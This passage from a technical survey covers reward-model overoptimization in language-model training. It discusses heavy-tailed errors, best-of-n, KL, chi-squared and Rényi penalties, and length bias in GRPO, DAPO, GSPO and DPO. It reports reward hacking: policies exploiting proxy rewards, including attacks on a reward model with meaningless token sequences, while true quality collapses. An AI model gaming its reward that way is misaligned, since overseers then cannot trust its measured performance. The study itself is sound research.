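None of this requires the error to be independent of utility, but their reassuring result does. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then utility at the penalized optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The Gibbs target shows why. It weights each answer by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{X/\beta}\,e^{V/\beta}$, and under independence the factor for the error has no effect on the distribution of utility. (For the target to exist at every $\beta$, the tails must be lighter than every exponential.)

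Kwa and colleagues prove similar results, also assuming independence, for a procedure that keeps only answers with a measured reward above some threshold. As the threshold rises, average utility falls back to its original level if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed.

The second of those outcomes can fail when the error depends on utility, even if the error averages zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest measured rewards then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average utility as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, but with either limit, stronger selection eventually stops raising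 average utility.

Taking the logarithm has a limited effect here as well. If $P(U > t) = t^{-3}$, then $\ln U$ has an exponential tail, which is light, so a fixed KL budget limits its expected value. But with a KL penalty instead of a budget, an optimum exists only if $\beta$ is above 1/3. Below that, the objective is still unbounded.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

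Random samples give little information about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best sequence had a reward about 1.9 higher than Llama's average, but Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in expected reward. The one-in-a-million exploit required far less KL divergence, partly because the reference model already produced it occasionally.

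The tests are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward rather than its error, and they did not establish that the error is independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect the two are not independent.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n from a formula:

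$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At $n = 1{,}000$ this is 5.9 nats. The formula follows from the earlier result that, when ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the answer's win rate against the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if different answers always have different rewards and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Under weaker conditions, it is only an upper bound.

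The bound can be very loose. In the exploit example, best-of-1,000 returns the exploit when at least one of the 1,000 samples is the exploit, which happens about once in a thousand times. If all other answers have exactly the same reward and the software breaks ties at random, the KL divergence is only 0.0059 nats. If the other answers are individually rare and differ even slightly in reward, best-of-1,000 also selects among them, and the KL divergence rises to about 5.9 nats even though the exploit is no more common.

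A softer version of best-of-n samples $n$ answers and picks one at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with reward. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, the softer version depends on the scale of the reward.

### Overoptimization curves and their horizontal axes

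In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far optimization can go before it makes a policy worse. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The gold reward rose and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising.

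With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

How reinforcement learning compares with best-of-n depends on the horizontal axis:

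| Horizontal axis | Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n |
|---|---|
| KL | Needs far more KL both to improve and to overoptimize |
| Square root of KL | Same order at every point, but the curves have different shapes |
| Proxy reward | Similar curve; lower gold reward at first, then a higher peak |

Taking the square root of KL changes the axis in the same way for both methods, so it can make a curve look straighter but cannot change which method has the higher gold reward at a given KL. Plotting against proxy reward instead can change which method is higher at a given point on the axis, because the two methods reach different proxy rewards at the same KL. The height of each peak is the same on all three axes, so reinforcement learning's higher peak does not depend on the choice of axis, though its apparent slowness mostly does.

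Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour.

Gao and colleagues' results also weaken the case for the KL penalty. For a given KL divergence, training with the penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although they caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

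*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. When win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced gold reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization.

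If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed error, selecting for a higher proxy reward would always raise the expected gold reward, though by less than the proxy reward rose. The fall in gold reward therefore needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, so they attribute the fall to dependence between error and utility, but they say the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier-tailed errors.

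### Why the square root, and how much data

The square root of KL is a natural axis only for certain reward scales. Mroueh proves that if the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{gain in expected reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

For normally distributed rewards, the Gibbs target reaches this limit, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. With an exponential tail, a large gain requires roughly one nat of KL per unit of reward, so doubling it takes only about twice the KL. An increasing transform of the proxy reward can turn one case into the other. Under best-of-n, such a transform changes the shape of the proxy-reward curve but leaves the gold-reward curve unchanged.

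Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the best achievable gold reward. They model gold rewards as independent normal variables and prove that the gain over the reference model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

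where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With well-chosen comparisons, a policy can get within a constant factor of this limit. Beyond a budget of about $\ln(pM)$, extra KL has no benefit that the data can support. Even with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second term in the minimum only from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, which raises the limit on the gain by 37%.

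Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each number of comparisons, they found the $n$ at which best-of-n had the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ 57.1%.

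The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they distinguish less clearly between $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the preference labels had no noise, but $\ln M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The rule covers only the peak, not the decline after it, and Aouad and colleagues did not test it by training a policy.

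### Penalties on large increases in probability

KL charges little for the exploit because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

The Rényi divergences are a related family with an adjustable order. At order 1 they equal KL, at order 2 they equal $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$, and higher orders put more weight on large ratios. The next table applies these measures to two policies that both give the exploit about one time in a thousand. The values for best-of-1,000 assume that no two answers tie.

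| Measure of distance | Targeted policy | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.0059 | 5.9 |
| Forward KL | 0.0010 | 992 |
| Chi-squared | 1.0 | 499 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.69 | 6.2 |

The targeted policy is closer to the reference model than best-of-1,000 is on every measure, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Best-of-1,000 is a thousand times further away than the targeted policy under reverse KL, but only nine times further away under the Rényi divergence of order 2.

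By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in expected reward is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. In the exploit example the standard deviation is 1,000, and the targeted policy, which gains about 1,000, is at the limit for its chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared budget of 0.01 would allow a gain of at most 100. A chi-squared budget therefore limits the gain even when the reward is heavy-tailed, as long as its variance is finite.

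In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed budget of Rényi divergence, of any order above 1, limits the expected reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, where a KL budget does not. They assume that the probability of a reward beyond $t$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-(t/C)^\theta}$, up to a constant factor, for some positive $\theta$. This excludes power laws such as $t^{-3}$. They also show that the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. Both results limit inflation of the measured reward, but neither guarantees that true utility improves.

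Their experiments change the spacing between rewards while keeping their order. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on a proxy reward raised to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10, with its sign preserved, and used a stronger reward model's score as the gold reward. With a KL penalty and a power above 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when a policy learned to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences.

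So the same ordering of answers can cause severe reward hacking on one reward scale and much less on another. The comparison between penalties is harder to interpret, because $\beta$ was 1 throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. The Rényi runs therefore also had a stronger penalty, which may explain some of the benefit.

### A guarantee from chi-squared regularization

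Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study training on a fixed set of preference comparisons. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal model under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ can make an answer up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the starting model does. Under their penalty, which adds half the chi-squared divergence to KL, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

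For example, suppose the reference model gives a safe answer (true reward 0.5) 50% of the time, a good answer (reward 1) 0.5%, a bad answer (reward 0) 0.5% and a useless answer (reward 0) 49%. A set of 100 comparisons may well include neither the good nor the bad answer, and the fitted reward model may then swap their rewards, giving the bad answer 1 and the good answer 0.

| Policy | Safe answer | Bad answer | True expected reward |
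|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared and KL, $\beta = 0.1$ | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

The KL-penalized optimum is worse than the reference model. Part of the difference between KL alone and the combined penalty again comes from penalty strength, but even with $\beta$ tuned separately for each, the best true reward is 0.42 with KL alone and 0.48 with the combined penalty.

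Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into an algorithm, χPO, by changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well. The number of comparisons χPO needs depends only on how well the data cover that policy, whereas for DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a model flexible enough to represent the optimum.

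The chi-squared penalty suppresses rare good answers as well as rare exploits, which hurts performance when the reward is accurate. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 1%, and all other answers have a reward of 0, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the correct answer 99.6% of the time under KL but only 8.7% under the combined penalty.

### Similar actions and different states

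When an agent takes many steps, the designer must decide whether the penalty should compare the actions it chooses or the states it reaches. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by one unit at each of 1,000 steps. The base policy moves it up 50% of the time and a new policy 55% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions averages 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the new policy has moved the quantity up by 100 units on average, more than three standard deviations from where the base policy usually leaves it, and the divergence between the final states is about 5 nats. Summing the per-step divergences also gives 5 nats, so in this example the change looks small only because the divergence is averaged over steps.

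Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a similar pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. When a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy, its distribution of actions was similar, but patients' glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

They propose penalizing the divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it encounters over time, with later steps discounted. Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ under the base policy. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy,

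$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the two occupancy measures. The inequality holds because the proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, and $\chi^2$ limits how much a policy can gain from the remainder. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the proxy must improve by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. Multiplying the proxy reward by a positive constant leaves the guarantee unchanged, but a nonlinear transform can change the correlation and so the guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can provide a general guarantee of this kind.

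They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
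| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| *Base policy, no training* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose environment, moving the penalty from actions to states and actions greatly changed the results, while replacing KL with chi-squared made little difference. In the gridworld, the large improvement occurred only with both changes. Penalties on states alone gave mixed results. KL on states had the best score in the pandemic environment, −10.24, but chi-squared on states barely beat the base policy in the traffic environment. In practice, a developer would also find it harder to choose the best penalty strength because the true reward is unknown.

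For the chatbot, each answer counts as a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. Chi-squared's lead over KL there, 16.94 to 16.81, is small compared with the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Measuring states instead of actions does not fix KL's weakness with heavy tails, because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, their result also applies to KL between occupancy measures.

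## Counting per token or per sequence

A language model's answer can count as one action or as a series of token choices. Both descriptions give the same update if the training code sums the tokens' contributions. Much training code averages them instead, which makes answer length part of the objective. Researchers disagree about which kind of average makes answers longer.

### One answer, many actions

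The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Taking the gradient and multiplying by the answer's advantage $A$ gives

$$A\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A\,\nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

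The left side treats the whole answer as one action. The right side treats every token as an action and gives each one the full advantage. Lambert calls these the bandit and MDP views, after two standard models of decision problems, and switching between them changes only the description.

Discounting would break the equality. With a discount of 0.999 per token, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would count for 37% of its full value at the first token, compared with about 90% in a 100-token answer, so the objective would favor shorter correct answers. Lambert notes that nearly all implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback avoid this by setting the discount to 1.

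### Dividing an answer's loss by its length

If the code divides each answer's sum by that answer's length, the effect is the same as replacing the advantage $A$ with $A/|y|$. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then counts for −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. A correct answer with an advantage of +1 counts for +0.01 or +0.001. This favors longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are correct.

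The next table shows one natural gradient step from four equally likely answers, which moves each answer's logit in proportion to its weight. The step size is 0.5 for sums and 50 for averages.

| Answer | Tokens | Before | After a step with sums | After a step with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | 25% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | 25% | 36.6% | 24.7% |
| Wrong, short | 100 | 25% | 13.4% | 14.2% |
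| Wrong, long | 1,000 | 25% | 13.4% | 22.3% |

With sums, correct and wrong answers both keep their average length of 550 tokens. With averages, correct answers shrink to about 450 tokens and wrong ones grow to about 650, while the average length of all answers falls slightly, to 523. So dividing by length lengthens the wrong answers but does not necessarily make a model's answers longer overall.

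The baseline causes the lengthening. If training holds the baseline $b$ fixed during a step, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-b}{|y|}\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r}{|y|}\right] - b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right]$$

The first term increases reward per token, which favours short correct answers and does not distinguish between wrong ones. The second term favours longer answers, whether correct or wrong. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected update when the code sums over tokens, but it creates an incentive for longer answers when the code divides by length. Both effects stop when every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, because all the advantages are zero.

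### The rules in GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO

GRPO takes the average within each answer and then averages over answers. DAPO adds up all the tokens in a group or batch and divides by their total number. Dr. GRPO divides every answer's sum by the same constant, such as the maximum length. (It also drops the division by the standard deviation.)

Lambert works through a batch of two answers, 4 and 7 tokens long, each with an advantage of 2. The last column sums the weights over each answer's tokens.

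| Rule | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Total weight, short and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| DAPO | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.73 and 1.27 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.57 and 1.00 |

When advantages are equal, the gradient of expected reward gives every token the same weight, rather than giving every sequence the same total weight. Dr. GRPO's rule gives this gradient up to a constant factor, which the step size can absorb.

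DAPO's rule comes close, but its denominator depends on the sampled answers. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight have 500 tokens each. If the eighth has 100 tokens, the code divides by 3,600, and if it has 1,000, the code divides by 4,500. Each token in the eighth answer therefore gets 1.25 times as much weight when the answer is short, whereas under GRPO it would get ten times as much. In a batch of 1,024 answers, the difference in weight shrinks to about 0.2%. The remaining bias is in the same direction as GRPO's.

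Normalizing each prompt's group separately has a larger effect. If eight answers to one prompt total 32,000 tokens and eight answers to another total 4,000, each token for the first prompt gets one-eighth the weight of each token for the second. This underweights tokens from prompts that need long answers, though it does not favour short answers over long ones within a prompt. Dividing by the token count of the whole batch avoids the underweighting.

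Many systems split a batch into pieces of a few answers each and add up the gradients. Lambert warns that this can reverse the balance between short and long answers. If each piece contains one answer and the code divides by the number of tokens in that piece, DAPO's rule becomes GRPO's.

### Which average lengthens answers

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, attributes the problem to dividing by each answer's length. It found the same division in several popular PPO implementations, some of which predate GRPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. The paper suggests that the practice came from pretraining, where software packs text into fixed-size blocks, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

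Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, also blame the per-answer average, but they trace that average to a broader assumption that every token deserves equal credit. *λ-GRPO* (2025) likewise attributes the bias to applying the advantage uniformly to all tokens. The derivation supports blaming the average, but not the uniform credit. Giving every token the full advantage produces the ordinary gradient, which has no length preference beyond what the reward implies. The bias appears when the code divides the advantage by the answer's length, so that each token receives $A/|y|$.

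Verma (2026) takes the opposite position in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, arguing that DAPO's token average lets long answers dominate the batch and rewards length regardless of correctness. Verma recommends averaging within each answer first. On this account, a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens.

That spreading happens under the rule Verma recommends. The token average, which Verma blames for it, gives every token of a 1,000-token wrong answer the same penalty as every token of a 100-token one. Verma also calls the token average the bias that Dr. GRPO was built to remove, but Dr. GRPO removed the average within each answer.

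Verma is right that long answers have larger gradients under a token average. If the gradients of different tokens were unrelated, the total gradient of a 1,000-token answer would be about 3.2 times that of a 100-token answer. Long answers can therefore add more noise to the update, but they do not bias its average direction towards length. Verma's advice to check which rule the software uses is sound under either account.

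Scheduling can also introduce a length bias. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, considered updating their one-billion-parameter mathematics model as soon as enough groups of answers had finished. They rejected this partly because groups that finish early contain shorter answers, so training on them more often might shorten the model's reasoning. They instead waited for complete sets of groups and chose the token average, which they acknowledged has its own length bias.

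### What happened in training

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from getting progressively longer while maintaining reasoning performance. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. The score shows that the method can work well, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the length rule, because Dr. GRPO changes two parts of the update at once.

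Samineni and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. A simpler method that raised the probability of correct answers and lowered that of wrong ones had the same effect. When they trained only on correct answers, neither kind became much longer.

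This fits the derivation, since the incentive to lengthen wrong answers exists only if they are penalized. But leaving out wrong answers changes much more than the length rule. Test accuracy was 71.4% with GRPO and 53.6% when training on correct answers alone. The problems that a more accurate model still fails are probably harder, and harder problems may produce longer answers under any rule. Training on both correct and wrong answers with sums instead of averages would separate these explanations.

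Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared GRPO's average with DAPO's more directly. GRPO's average made training unstable for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and made its wrong answers much longer than its correct ones. Training with the same average was stable for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions.

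Differences in how much answer lengths vary may explain the result. Among answers to a single prompt, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for the first model and 0.45 times the mean for the second. When lengths vary more, so do the weights $1/|y|$. The effect of GRPO's rule therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the formula.

Nohara and colleagues also tried to shorten answers by sampling 16 per prompt and training only on the eight shortest, but answers grew longer, particularly late in training. The researchers suspect that the filter removed long wrong answers that training would otherwise have penalized. If so, this is a stronger form of the same mechanism, because the filter gives those answers a weight of zero.

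Correcting the length rule does not necessarily change other conclusions about training. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and found the same performance trends with GRPO and with the version that corrects for length.

### Whether longer answers show learned reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on worked solutions, wrote steadily longer answers as it trained. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work and correct mistakes. The length bias is another possible explanation, but it does not rule out the first.

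*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify" before reinforcement learning turned it into R1-Zero. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its self-reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. The phrases are therefore weak evidence of a new skill, whatever their effect on length.

Nohara and colleagues trained many models with different length penalties to test how answer length relates to accuracy. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000. Raising the evaluation limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens did not change the pattern for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so cut-off answers do not explain it.

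Longer responses also came with better performance. Nohara and colleagues sampled each model many times on each problem and found its most common answer. For models that wrote more, that answer was correct on more problems, even where their average accuracy had stopped rising. Their individual samples were more scattered around that answer. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, average accuracy also rose with length, from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

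A rise in average length by itself is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning. Separate plots of the lengths of correct and wrong answers, for a fixed set of problems, are more informative. If only the wrong answers get longer, the length rule is a likely cause. If longer correct answers come with higher accuracy on those problems, learned reasoning is a better explanation.

Whether answers become longer or shorter during training can depend on settings unrelated to the reward. In a preliminary experiment, Nohara and colleagues made many small updates from each large batch of sampled answers, and answers became shorter while accuracy fell. When they made only one update per batch, answers became longer and accuracy stayed stable.

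### Importance ratios and clipping

Making several updates from one batch raises a further question about counting. After the first update, the policy $\pi$ is no longer the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that produced the answers. An importance ratio corrects for the difference by giving more weight to answers that have become more likely. For a whole answer, the exact correction is

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

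If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, this product is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate ratio for each token, which here is 1.01. They clip this ratio, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio is outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 and the update would push it further out. None of the 1,000 tokens is clipped here, because 1.01 is well inside that range.

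Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole answer, but takes the geometric mean over its tokens:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

In the example this is also 1.01. Geometric means vary much less than token ratios, so GSPO needs a much narrower band. One later study used a band of 0.998 to 1.0025, with which GSPO would clip the entire answer if its advantage were positive. Verma warns that GSPO would hardly ever clip with the token-level band of 0.8 to 1.2, while applying that band to the raw product would clip almost everything.

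A change concentrated in one token has the opposite result. If one token out of 1,000 doubles in probability and the others stay the same, GRPO clips that token when the advantage is positive. GSPO clips nothing, because the geometric mean of the token ratios is only 1.0007. So GRPO's clipping limits large changes to individual tokens, while GSPO's limits small changes spread over an answer.

Developers use GSPO mainly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In Verma's runs with a 30-billion-parameter model of this type, about 10% of tokens went to a different main subnetwork after an update, which can make those tokens' ratios erratic. Averaging over the whole answer reduces this variation.

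Prignano and colleagues point out another problem with ratios, that a small change in probability can push a rare token outside the band. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.13% has a ratio of 1.3, while one that goes from 60% to 70% has a ratio of 1.17. Their method limits the difference between probabilities instead, so the second change counts as far larger than the first. Choosing between ratios and differences, like choosing the band, changes which updates training permits.

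### GSPO's effect on length

Lambert's summary of the algorithms credits GSPO with preventing length bias. Taking the geometric mean does make clipping comparable across lengths. But the gradient of GSPO's objective, without clipping, contains a factor that works against this description:

$$\nabla\big(s(y)\,A\big) = s(y)\,\frac{A}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

On the first update $s(y) = 1$, so the weight is $A/|y|$, as in GRPO. The exponent in the ratio reintroduces the division by length.

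Liu, Yin and colleagues derived this gradient in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) and examined its effect on training. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on one dataset, its answers became longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO, although only the loss function differed. They think this happened because GSPO clips whole answers, and their clipping band, which is wider above 1 than below it, clips more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and the factor $1/|y|$ gives more weight to the short ones.

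When Liu and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems to the data, answers grew longer under GSPO as well. GSPO therefore shortens answers only for some combinations of model and data, and the gradient alone does not establish a general rule.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the factor $1/|y|$. This restores the ordinary sequence gradient on the first update. Later updates still use the geometric mean instead of the exact ratio, and clipping works as it does in GSPO.

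| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average answer length, in tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average over four mathematics tests | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Average answer length, in tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |

The smaller model's answers were 51% longer and the larger model's were 63% longer, and accuracy rose for both. On the vision-language model, LUSPO averaged 45.6% over six tests, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO, although GRPO scored higher on two of them.

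These results support removing the factor when GSPO has made answers too short. They do not show that extra length caused the improvement, because the correction also changes how much the model learns from each long answer. "Length-unbiased" describes only the gradient, so an unbiased update will still make answers longer if long answers are more often correct.

### Summed and averaged log-ratios in preference training

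Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the same question. For a pair in which raters preferred answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$, it minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\Big(\beta\big[h(y^+) - h(y^-)\big]\Big), \qquad h(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum $h$ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model for the whole answer. Under the KL-penalized objective, $\beta h$ equals the answer's reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the standard loss follows from that objective. A length-normalized version divides $h$ by $|y|$.

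Prignano and colleagues chose the average because a sum can grow with length for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose training makes every token 0.1% more likely, in good and bad answers alike. The summed log-ratio rises by about 1 for a 1,000-token answer but only 0.1 for a 100-token answer, a difference of 0.9 in favor of the longer one. If raters usually preferred the longer answer, the model could reduce its loss this way without learning what made the answers better. With averages, both log-ratios rise by 0.001, so neither answer gains an advantage.

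The averaged objective still depends on length, because averaging multiplies the push on each token by $1/|y|$. A preferred answer of 100 tokens gets ten times as much push per token as one of 1,000, which on the update reading favours short preferred answers.

Averaging log-ratios over tokens can make the optimal policy favour long answers. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to a good answer of 100 tokens, a good answer of 1,000 tokens and a bad answer of 100 tokens. Raters are indifferent between the good answers and prefer each to the bad one 73% of the time. With summed log-ratios and enough data, the optimal policy keeps the good answers equally likely at any $\beta$. With averaged log-ratios and $\beta = 5$, the value Prignano and colleagues used, it gives the long one 64% and the short one 36%. This is because the averaged loss fixes the average change in log-probability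 per token, and the same average change multiplies the probability of a longer answer by more.

Summing therefore matches the KL-penalized objective better, while averaging protects against one shortcut that a partly trained model may take. Averaging also changes the policy that perfect training would produce, so it is inaccurate to describe it as only putting the two answers on a common scale.

### Total KL and KL per token

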